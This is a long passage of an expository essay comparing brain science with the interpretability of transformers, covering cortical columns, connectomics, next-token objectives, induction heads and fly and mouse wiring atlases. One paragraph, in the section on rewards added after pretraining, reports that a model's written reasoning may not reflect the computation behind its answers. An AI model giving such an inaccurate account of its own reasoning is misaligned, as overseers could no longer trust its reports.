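The cortex is also organised vertically. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported that cells directly above and below one another in the touch area of a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of stimulus. He called such a group a column. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found columns in the visual cortex in which most cells respond more strongly to the same eye. *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* describes these ocular dominance columns as stripes about 400 micrometres wide in macaques. For decades many neuroscientists regarded the column as the building block of the cortex.

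Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed half a century of work on cortical columns in 2005 and concluded that the column may have no function. They compared species, reasoning that if ocular dominance columns serve a purpose, animals without them should see worse in some way. Nobody had found a visual ability that depends on them. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* cites the tree shrew as an animal that lacks them entirely. Some squirrel monkeys have columns like a macaque's and others have none, and in one animal, according to *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, only part of the first visual area had them. Hubel and Wiesel's successors had supposed that the columns help with depth perception, but a squirrel monkey apparently had cells capable of it anyway.

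The comparison has since become a little less clear-cut. Researchers had long believed that rodents lack ocular dominance columns, but in 2025 *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* reported something similar in mice. Species that seem to have no columns may therefore have faint ones. This does not explain the squirrel monkeys, though, and Horton and Adams's argument against the ocular dominance column still seems strong. Their argument is weaker against columns in general, because the word covers several different structures.

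A column can be useful to an interpreter even if it has no function. Someone who knows that an electrode is in a left-eye column can predict which eye will drive the next cell. But the columns may exist only because cells with similar inputs end up together as the brain grows, or because grouping them reduces the amount of wiring, as Whittington and Dorrell's argument about the resources axons require would suggest. If so, an interpreter who treats a column as a module and asks what it computes might be asking a question with no answer.

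### Which neighbours connect

Two cells can lie side by side in the cortex without being connected, so researchers have also asked whether connected cells have similar functions. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) uses the MICrONS data, which combine recordings and wiring from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Researchers used microscopes to record an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced the tissue, imaged it with an electron microscope, and matched recorded cells to cells in the wiring diagram. The analysis covers 148 neurons whose axons people had carefully checked, and 4,811 of the neurons those 148 connect to.

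Ding and colleagues first trained an artificial network to predict each cell's responses, which let them compare cells on far more videos than the mouse had seen. Cells might connect just because their branches happen to meet, so for each axon they compared the connected cells with cells whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of it but received no synapse from it. Within the first visual area, axons made only about one synapse for every millimetre they ran this close to a dendrite.

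Connected cells responded more alike than cells that came close without connecting, which in turn responded more alike than other cells in the same area. This held within areas, between areas in both directions, and across many combinations of layers. Location and wiring also carried different information. An axon tended to run near cells that responded to the same part of the scene or to the same features as its own cell. Among the cells it came near, only similarity in features made a synapse more likely.

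These are small tendencies in a large set of data. Pairs with more similar responses had larger synapses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of one percent of the variation in size. An interpreter could not infer a cell's preferred stimulus from its list of partners the way Seung did with the fly's Dm3 cells. The rule also comes from a single animal, and the team could not confirm it for simple preferences about the angle of edges among upper-layer cells in the primary visual cortex. They suspect this is because nearly all the cells in that spot prefer similar angles.

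The same tendency appeared in an artificial network of 1,000 units that the team trained to classify images. Training made connections between similar units more common, and removing those connections damaged performance more than removing equally strong connections chosen at random. Nobody had designed this tendency into the network, so it may reflect what learning does to networks with recurrent connections more than it reflects the anatomy of mice.

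### Signals everywhere, damage somewhere

On a larger scale, anatomists often name brain regions after a function. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published the largest test so far of how far functions are confined to particular regions. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to centre it and earn a reward. The researchers recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 regions, although only about 75,000 met the strictest criteria for a single, well-separated cell.

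Signals about the patch appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Signals about the choice were much more widespread. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere. A researcher who had recorded from only one region and found cells that predicted the mouse's choice could easily have called that region a decision area.

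But a signal can be present in a region that makes no use of it. A mouse turning a wheel moves its paws and face and shifts its posture, and signals about these movements may reach most of its brain, just as the clock signal reaches most of a chip. A map from mice may also overstate how far signals spread in primates. Magrou, Joyce and Arnsten compare wiring between cortical areas in mice, marmosets and macaques and describe the mouse's connections as very widespread.

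The effects of brain damage suggest that functions are more localized. The death of dopamine cells in the substantia nigra, Helm-Burger's example of a module that stays in place, causes the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, even though many other regions carry signals about movement. In most people, language also depends on a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. A stroke there can take away the ability to speak or understand language while leaving much of a person's other reasoning intact.

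The exact location of the language areas varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a test called a localiser. The volunteer lies in a scanner and reads sentences, then lists of invented words such as "florp". The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language areas. Researchers know roughly where to look from anatomy and use the test to find the boundaries.

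### Depth, heads and experts in a transformer

The fixed order of a transformer's layers limits what each can do. The first layer has only individual tokens to work with, and the last must produce something the model can turn into a next word. In 2024 Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark proposed that models work in four broad stages: assembling tokens into words and phrases, building up features, combining these into predictions, and sharpening the result. The boundaries between stages are loose. When the researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, the models kept between 72 and 95 percent of their original accuracy without further training, although interfering with the first layer did far more harm. A component's depth therefore gives an interpreter a rough idea of the kind of work it does, as a neuron's cortical region does, but the exact layer number means little.

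A head's number within its layer is almost no guide to its function, since the design treats every head in the layer alike. Engineers have built in some exceptions. In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values, so the heads in a group select from the same information. Google's Gemma 3 alternates five layers whose heads can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens with one layer whose heads can attend to the whole text. A researcher looking for the head that recalls a name from twenty pages earlier can therefore rule out five-sixths of the layers before running the model.

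Localisers work on language models too. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues gave 18 models the sentences and invented words from the human test and selected the small share of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the invented words. Switching off these units made the models much worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number at random had little effect. The selected units' activity also matched recordings from human language areas better than that of random units. Using localisers for reasoning and for understanding other people's minds, the team found specialised units in some models but not others.

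This is evidence of specialisation but not of a language *region*, because the method chose units by their responses, wherever they were in the model. The model's design gave no indication of where to look. The units were also individual coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes the architecture leaves arbitrary, so a "language unit" may only be an axis that happens to carry much of the relevant activity.

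Mixture-of-experts models look more like a brain with regions, because each token uses only a few of the experts. Despite the name, an expert does not necessarily specialise in a subject such as law or chemistry. When Mistral AI examined its model Mixtral in 2024, it found that biology and philosophy papers went to nearly the same mix of experts. The choice of expert depended more on the form of the text, and indentation in computer code, for example, tended to go to the same experts. OLMoE, an open model released later that year, had noticeably more specialised experts, both by subject and by vocabulary. Its developers suggested that Mixtral's experts might be so alike because they had started as copies of one MLP.

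Engineers also usually penalise uneven use of the experts during training, which makes an expert less likely to handle only a rare subject. The design therefore influences how specialised the experts become, but not which expert gets which speciality, because swapping two experts along with their entries in the router doesn't change what the model computes.

Specialities can also move. In 2024, Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez removed the neurons for particular concepts from language models. After a little more training, the models recovered. Some of the lost concepts reappeared in neurons that had already represented something similar, and some of the more advanced concepts moved to earlier layers. An interpreter who had labelled the neurons before the extra training would have had to locate those concepts again.

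Functions in a brain can move as well, if its inputs change early enough. *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex* describes experiments that redirected signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed the same kind of modules for the angles of edges that the visual cortex usually has. Vision is normally at the back of a ferret's brain mostly because signals from the eyes arrive there, and inputs probably determine where functions develop in much of the human cortex too. A region's position predicts its function because position determines which inputs it receives. In a transformer, all the heads in a layer read the same stream, and so do all the experts, so depth is almost the only kind of position that can make a difference.

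## Training objectives, training records and brain development

The rewired ferrets grew visual modules in their auditory cortex because signals from the eyes reached it early in life. An interpreter who knows how a network developed may therefore be able to predict things that its finished structure does not show. Engineers choose a transformer's training objective and can record every step of its training. Biologists know roughly how the brains of a species develop, but they have no stated objective for any brain and almost no record of what shaped a particular one.

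### Predicting errors from the next-token objective

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a language model's mistakes from the task that made up most of its training, predicting the next token of internet text (autoregression). They compare this to explaining human back pain by the fact that we walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four. A model trained to predict text might have similar trouble when asked to decode a cipher.

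Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. Given an input, the model should choose the output that maximises

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so only one output fits a coded message. The first factor on the right is zero for every other output, so the correct answer's frequency in text should not matter. But a trained network only estimates that factor. Suppose it gives a likelihood of 0.9 to the correct word, "chanted", and 0.1 to "changed", which is 100 times as probable in that sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so the wrong word scores higher. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would decode probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones. They also expected models to do better on common ciphers than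 on rare ones, because a model trained on few examples of a task will estimate the likelihood badly.

Both predictions were right. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. It was correct at least half the time for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, the three most common on the internet, and less than 3 percent of the time for every other shift. In one message, "their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with the more probable "changed". McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found similar effects in most of them. The probability of the input mattered much less, except when models had to recall public figures' birthdays. They had expected this exception because a birthday can only come from memory.

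These predictions were made before measurement and held for models from four developers. However, they concern behaviour and do not identify which heads or neurons produce the errors. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that any system modelling the statistics of text would probably show the same sensitivity, so the results do not depend on the exact form of the objective.

### Retests on reasoning models

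GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that even GPT-4 improved from zero on most shifts to an average of 32 percent when prompted to write out its steps. The test of the prediction is whether the pattern persists in models that engineers have also trained to reason.

Answer probability still affected accuracy in o1, OpenAI's first model optimized for reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on the cipher rose from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but this was partly because the tasks had become too easy. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with "i" and o1 had to compare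 later letters, it was more accurate at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words with nearly perfect accuracy, but used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters.

Later models have nearly eliminated errors on the rare ciphers. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, report that o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, decoded 98.4 percent of test words across all 25 shifts. They used only words from the most probable group, so the result does not show whether improbable answers are still harder. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) suggests that a similar difficulty persists. Models answered questions about data in tables, then answered them again after researchers altered the data to contradict the facts. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 77 to 58 percent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 95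 to 89. Both are small members of their families, and a stronger model may show no drop.

The objective implies that a model will prefer some answers to others, but an interpreter still has to measure which ones. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string is no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would give each of the 26 possibilities (including no shift) the same probability. All three models favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed between models.

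### One objective, several algorithms

A training objective constrains a network's behaviour more than its mechanisms. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers had already worked out how one small transformer did these sums when *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that other networks trained on the same task do them differently.

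Both methods place each number $a$ on a circle at angle $ka$. On a twelve-hour dial, $k$ is 30 degrees, so 8 lies at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. The method called Clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates. The sum is 420 degrees, the same as 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The method called Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points instead:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

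The midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and the MLP doubles this to get 420. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting scores for a possible answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

An interpreter can use the extra factor to tell the methods apart. The numbers 12 and 6, for example, are on opposite sides of the dial, so their midpoint is the centre and Pizza's score is zero for every answer. Networks that use Pizza compensate by using several circles, each with a different $k$.

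Whether a network learned the Clock or Pizza method depended on its width and on how strongly its attention varied with the input, and the switch between them was abrupt. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. Knowing the architecture as well as the objective could therefore have helped an interpreter guess the method, but only after someone had mapped which architectures led to which method.

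The two methods may be more alike than they look. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network narrow down the answer in a way that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and 1 when divided by 3, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the correct answer scores well with every group. If this is right, the objective, perhaps together with the way networks learn, determines the general strategy but not how the network carries it out.

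### Rewards added after pretraining

Most current models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. The model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One can write the objective as the average score. But the score may come from software tests, a proof checker or a second network's prediction of what people would like, so an interpreter who knows the formula may still not know what training rewards.

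A simple case shows what each objective contributes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers that learned to multiply from examples, only some of which included the working. If a quarter of the examples include it, a model that has learned to imitate the mixture writes out the working about a quarter of the time. In some runs, the model was right about that often when researchers sampled its answers at random, but almost never when they always took its most probable output. Testing only the most probable output would therefore have missed an ability the model already had. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning at various points in training. The answers grew longer and accuracy rose quickly, in some cases from about zero to 100 percent, provided that the earlier training had given the model some grasp of the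 task.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found a similar dependence in models that learned from human chess games and then practised on chess puzzles. Their prediction error after the first stage was a good guide to their performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The stages can also overlap. *RLP* (2025) uses reinforcement during pretraining by rewarding a model for writing thoughts that help it predict the next token.

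Knowing how a model was rewarded can also give an interpreter reason to distrust the model's account of itself. If only the final answer is scored, training does not directly reward written reasoning for matching the computation that produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which also cites a study in which 30 to 60 percent of reasoning steps had little effect on models' answers. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further, suggesting that these models do something closer to retrieving worked examples than to following an algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that a well-known negative result came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Models that solve open problems in mathematics cannot be retrieving the solutions whole.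 But an interpreter cannot use the objective to choose between Kambhampati's account and Bubeck's, because both are compatible with a reward for correct answers.

### Candidate objectives for a brain

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but this objective is too general to predict what a neuron in the visual cortex will do. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for narrower objectives that parts of the brain might meet.

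Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons code their inputs efficiently, without wasting their limited range of responses. In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested this on cells just behind the photoreceptors of a fly's eye. A cell that uses all its response levels equally often should respond to a contrast $c$ with

$$r(c) = r_{\max}\int_{-\infty}^{c} p(c')\,dc'$$

where $p$ is the distribution of contrasts in the fly's surroundings. Half of all contrasts are below the median, for example, so the median should produce half the maximum response. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the curve and found that the cells followed it closely. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild natural images from as few active units as possible, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and got units that responded to edges at particular angles, like cells in the first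 visual area. Efficient coding has made good predictions near the senses. It is less useful further in, because it says how to transmit information but not what the animal needs it for.

Another candidate comes from reinforcement learning. Let $V_t$ be the reward an animal expects in the future at time $t$, and $r_t$ the reward it has just received. The reward-prediction error, ignoring any discount for delay, is

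$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect juice after a light. If the juice is worth 1, an unexpected light raises the predicted value $V$ from 0 to 1, so the prediction error $\delta$ is 1. When the juice arrives as expected, $\delta$ is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If it does not arrive, $\delta$ is $-1$. The neurons fired in a burst at the light, did not change their firing when the expected juice arrived, and fell briefly silent when it was missing.

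Few theories in neuroscience have predicted recordings so well, though dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and movement. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued, from experiments on mice, that dopamine better fits a different rule in which the animal looks back from a reward to infer its cause. Either way, the equation describes how an animal could learn to get more reward, but it is only part of an objective because it takes $r_t$ as given. An interpreter would still need to know what the brain counts as rewarding.

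Researchers can also test a guess about a brain's objective by training an artificial network on that objective and comparing the network with the brain, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with optic flow in the fly. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons high in the monkey visual system better than earlier models. This seemed to suggest that the objective was recognition, but by 2021 networks trained without object labels predicted the same neurons' responses about as well.

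A match between a network and a brain can also depend on design choices that have little to do with the task. Several teams had reported that networks trained to keep track of their location develop units like the brain's grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks. Most learned the task, but grid-like units appeared only when the networks reported their position in particular ways. A network's resemblance to a brain is therefore only weak evidence that the two share an objective until researchers have tried other objectives and designs.

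### A learning part and a steering part

The brain may have many objectives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution built in many specific objectives, which train different parts of the cortex. It also describes a more detailed theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, in which more than 90 percent of the brain learns from scratch. This part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. At first its outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones, like those of an untrained network. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem with innate circuits that supply rewards, drives and reflexes.

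Byrnes compares the steering circuits to business logic, the long list of specific rules in a company's software. *Book review*, an essay on the hypothalamus, gives an example in code. If the animal is about to starve, the rule reduces its sex drive, raises its pain tolerance and increases the reward for eating. In this theory, the steering part sets the reward $r_t$, and the learning part learns how to get it. The steering part does not have to understand the learning part's thoughts, just as a chess player's hypothalamus does not have to understand chess.

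Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find support for the division in atlases of the mouse brain. The regions with the most neurons, such as the cortex and cerebellum, do not have the most types of neuron. The greatest variety is in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures. Chen and Macosko describe the number of types $T$ in a region with $N$ neurons by a power law:

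$$T \propto N^{\beta}$$

with a small exponent $\beta$ in the learning regions and a larger one, above 1, in the steering regions. If $\beta$ were 0.2, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only 2.5 times as many types. They argue that a general learning circuit can grow by repetition, while each innate behaviour needs special parts. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order and in time with breathing. Stimulating particular cell groups in the steering regions of rodents can produce thirst, itching or nausea.

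If the theory were correct, it would help a good deal in interpreting an emulation. Labels from one brain's hypothalamus should carry over to another's, whereas most of what the cortex represents would depend on experience. Interpreters could also look for the cells that learn to predict innate signals such as pain, and investigate which patterns of cortical activity drive them.

One objection is that cell counts show that a region repeats its parts, but not that it learns from scratch. The fly's optic lobe also repeats one small circuit, yet Lappalainen and colleagues could predict much of what its cells do without any account of the fly's experience. It is also unclear when learning from scratch begins, since waves of spontaneous activity from the retina help to organise the visual system before an animal can see. If this activity counts as learning, the theory is hard to test at birth.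 In 2015 researchers studied head-direction cells in a region that Byrnes's division would place on the learning side, and found that the cells were coordinated before rat pups opened their eyes.

Byrnes can accept some innate structure, because a convolutional network also learns from scratch even though its design favours local patterns. But each addition of innate structure makes the theory less informative about what the cortex contains. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank alter the priorities of the steering part, so it is not completely fixed. People also learn a great deal by imitating those around them, which may depend less on innate rewards than the theory implies.

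### Snapshots of a network in training

Engineers can save a transformer's weights at any point in training, and an interpreter can then study each snapshot as a separate network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues did this with 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), saving dozens of snapshots for many of them. They wanted to know how models learn to use a long prompt, so they subtracted the prediction error on the 50th token from the error on the 500th. The more a model benefits from the extra text, the further this difference falls below zero.

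"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked language models' loss on the 500th token of a context minus their loss on the 50th over the course of training. In every model with more than one layer, this difference dropped sharply during a short period early in training. Induction heads, which complete repeated phrases, formed in the same period, and the otherwise smooth curve of overall prediction error had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, showed no such change.

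Because the formation of induction heads and the improvement in using the prompt happen together, they might have a common cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form by changing the architecture so that each head could mix information from the previous token into what it compares. Induction heads then appeared earlier, or in one-layer models for the first time, and the improvement in using the prompt appeared when they did. Removing induction heads from small trained models took away most of their ability to use the prompt. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability was only correlational.

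Removing a component from a finished model shows what the model relies on now, but not how the ability developed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to label an item by finding a matching one in the prompt, which contained two possible labels. The models first learned to pick one of the two at random, then their accuracy jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output made almost no difference to the finished network, but the same cut hurt performance earlier in training. Those heads had once contributed directly to the answers, which an interpreter with only the final weights could not have known.

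The researchers also held chosen activations at fixed values throughout training, a method they call artificial optogenetics. If one part of the circuit works perfectly from the start, the remaining learning time shows how long the other parts take to learn. Using this method, they traced the sudden jump to three smaller circuits that have to develop together.

Other researchers vary a network's training data. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares a model trained on language alone with three first trained on formal material such as logical derivations, and tracks their accuracy on many small tasks as they learn language. Developmental biologists similarly raise animals in altered surroundings, but they cannot raise the same animal again under different conditions.

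Outsiders can do such work only if developers release the training record. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 snapshots of each model in its Pythia series in 2023, along with the training data in its original order. Companies that release a model's weights usually don't publish snapshots from training or the training data.

### How a brain is built

Biologists know brain development mainly as a programme that members of a species share. In the worm *C. elegans*, this programme hardly varies between individuals. By 1983, John Sulston and colleagues had traced every cell in the adult worm back through a series of divisions to the fertilised egg. A cell's lineage, its place in this tree of divisions, identifies it exactly.

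Lineage is less precise in mammals, but still informative. Progenitor cells in the growing cortex produce neurons for the deep layers first and for the upper layers later, so a neuron's birth date predicts its layer. Studies of mice in 2009 and 2012 found that excitatory cells descended from the same progenitor were more likely to connect to one another and to respond most strongly to edges at similar angles. Knowing the family tree could therefore help an interpreter predict which neighbouring pyramidal cells have similar functions. Cell type does not provide this information, and an ordinary scan of an adult brain does not record the tree.

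Axons find their targets partly by chemical signals. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back to their original targets, and the frogs snapped downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct the mistake. Biologists have since found that axons from different parts of the retina carry different amounts of certain receptor molecules and match them to gradients of other molecules in the target area. A few gradients can arrange about a million axons into a map of the visual field, which is why the map appears in the same place and orientation in every individual.

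Experience then adjusts the wiring, in some cases only during a critical period. Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for weeks or months. Afterwards, most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye, while closing an adult cat's eye had little effect. Artificial networks can have critical periods too. In experiments by Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto, image classifiers that saw blurred pictures for too long at the start of training never fully caught up, even after much further training on sharp ones. Unlike Hubel and Wiesel, these researchers could repeat the run and end the blur at any step they chose.

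### The genomic bottleneck

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals rely much less on learning than artificial networks do, since many can walk or find food soon after birth. The wiring behind these abilities has to come from the genome, which is nevertheless too small to specify every connection.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is about $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has some $10^{14}$ synapses. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would need

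$$10^{14} \times 36 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. With the higher count of 170 trillion synapses, the ratio reaches a million. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the gap as at least six orders of magnitude and calls it the genomic bottleneck. A worm has no such problem. Its roughly 7,000 synapses would take about 7 kilobytes to list, and its genome holds 25 megabytes.

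A human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. Rules about cell types would fit easily. For 5,000 types, a table showing which pairs may connect has 25 million entries, or about 3 megabytes at one bit each. Rules based on gradients, like those that guide axons from the eye, take up even less space. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that brains built under the genome's size limit should use efficient, multipurpose modules.

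Simulations give some support to the idea that such rules make a network simpler. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network stands in for the genome and generates the weights of a larger one. The larger network did as well on two memory tasks as one trained directly, and its weights were far more compressible. The tasks were simple, though, and a brain keeps changing its connections for decades after the genome has guided its initial wiring.

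The program that defines a transformer can be a few kilobytes long, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the genome's 750 megabytes. The comparison is rough, because the program relies on large software libraries and the genome relies on the machinery of a living cell. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, and much of it may do nothing, so 750 megabytes is only an upper limit on the brain's innate structure. The transformer's few kilobytes of general-purpose code contain nothing about faces, snakes or grammar, so whatever the transformer represents about them came from training. Some of what a brain represents about them could be innate, and the innate part should be similar in other people.

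Short instructions for producing a system do not necessarily explain how it works. Researchers could in principle reproduce all of a transformer's weights from its code, training data and random seed, but they would still have to work out what the weights do. Biologists can sequence an entire genome, but they cannot yet derive the brain's wiring diagram from it.

### What a scan leaves out

A scan of an adult brain is like the last snapshot of a training run, without the earlier snapshots or the data. Many histories could have led to the same synapses, so an interpreter could not run the emulation backwards to recover the actual one. If some connections had mattered in infancy but now did little, like the first-layer heads in the small transformers, the scan might not show that they were leftovers. The person's memories would be a poor substitute for a training record, since they omit the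 first few years, when much of the visual system takes shape.

Interpreters could start a record when the emulation first runs. They could save its state, teach it a new face, and compare the synapses before and after, or restore the saved state and teach it a different face. The results would be only as accurate as the simulated rules for changing synapses, which are among the least certain parts of any emulation. The record would also begin in an adult brain, after many critical periods had closed.

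## What brain atlases supply, and what they would add to an emulation

Interpreters who have a scan of a brain but no record of how it developed can still consult the atlases that neuroscientists have spent years building. These reference maps label places or cells by region, cell type, transmitter or connections. An atlas always comes from brains other than the one being explained, so its labels help only if they also apply to that brain.

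### Wiring maps of the fly

The fruit fly has the best atlases of any animal with a complex brain. FlyWire, a map of one female's brain, has 139,255 neurons, which Schlegel and colleagues sorted into 8,453 types. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) catalogues some 53,000 neurons of 732 types in a male's right optic lobe. It also matches many of the types to fly strains in which researchers can target that type alone, so a reader who finds an interesting cell can often order the flies needed to test it.

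FlyWire stops at the neck. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a map of about 156,000 neurons in another female's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, published in *Cell* in September 2026, maps the whole central nervous system of the male whose optic lobe Nern and colleagues had catalogued. In their 2025 preprint, Berg, Beckett and colleagues counted 166,691 neurons and 11,691 types.

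A map that joins the brain and nerve cord lets researchers follow a pathway from a sense organ to a muscle in one animal. Researchers used the joined female map to estimate how strongly any neuron influences any other. They modeled a steady signal in the first neuron and calculated each later cell's activity by adding up its inputs, each weighted by its share of the cell's input synapses. If A supplies 20 of B's 100 input synapses and B supplies half of C's, a signal of 1 in A becomes 0.2 in B and 0.1 in C. By this measure, the cells that drive muscles and glands are influenced most by sensory neurons in the same part of the body. The scores don't account for whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the researchers call them "no substitute for experiments".

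The maps include nearly all the neurons, but many synapses are not yet linked to them. Software found about 130 million synapses in FlyWire, but only 54.5 million, or 42 percent, join two identified neurons. That share is 40.1 percent in the male map and 18 percent in the joined female map. Many of the other synapses are on thin twigs that nobody has reattached to a neuron.

Missing synapses do less harm than one might expect, because connected cells in the fly usually share several. If a map keeps 42 percent of synapses and loses the rest independently, a two-synapse connection will disappear about a third of the time ($0.58^2 \approx 0.34$), while a 20-synapse connection will almost never disappear. In practice the losses are not independent, since losing a twig removes every synapse on it. Other gaps are more systematic. Galili, Jefferis and Costa (2022), in *Connectomics and the neural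 basis of behaviour*, explain that laboratories choose stains and software to pick out neurons and chemical synapses, so the maps lack electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and largely leave out the supporting cells called glia.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse and one of human

Wiring atlases of mammalian brains still cover only fragments. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS data were produced. After 14 recording sessions, the team cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, with staff watching the machine around the clock, and then imaged the slices for six months. The volume holds more than 200,000 cells and 524 million detected synapses. In samples checked by hand, 96 percent of the synapses the software reported were real, and it found 89 percent of those present.

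Axons are the weakest part of the reconstruction. The software could separate 84,035 individual neurons, but by the 2024 release people had checked the axons of only 1,433 of them, and to varying extents. Each axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time worker makes 400 to 600 a week when extending axons.

Unchecked wiring data can be badly misleading. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory cells initially seemed to share four or more synapses. An automatic check found that about 97 percent of these pairs resulted from the software merging pieces of different cells. Interpreters of an emulation built from such an unchecked scan would find thousands of strong connections in it that never existed in the animal.

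The human counterpart, H01, is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024) describes about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, in 1.4 petabytes of data. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced the first public release, which had 104 fully checked cells. H01 includes no recordings of activity. It is about a millionth of a brain, so most long axons leave it before reaching their targets.

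### Catalogues of cell types

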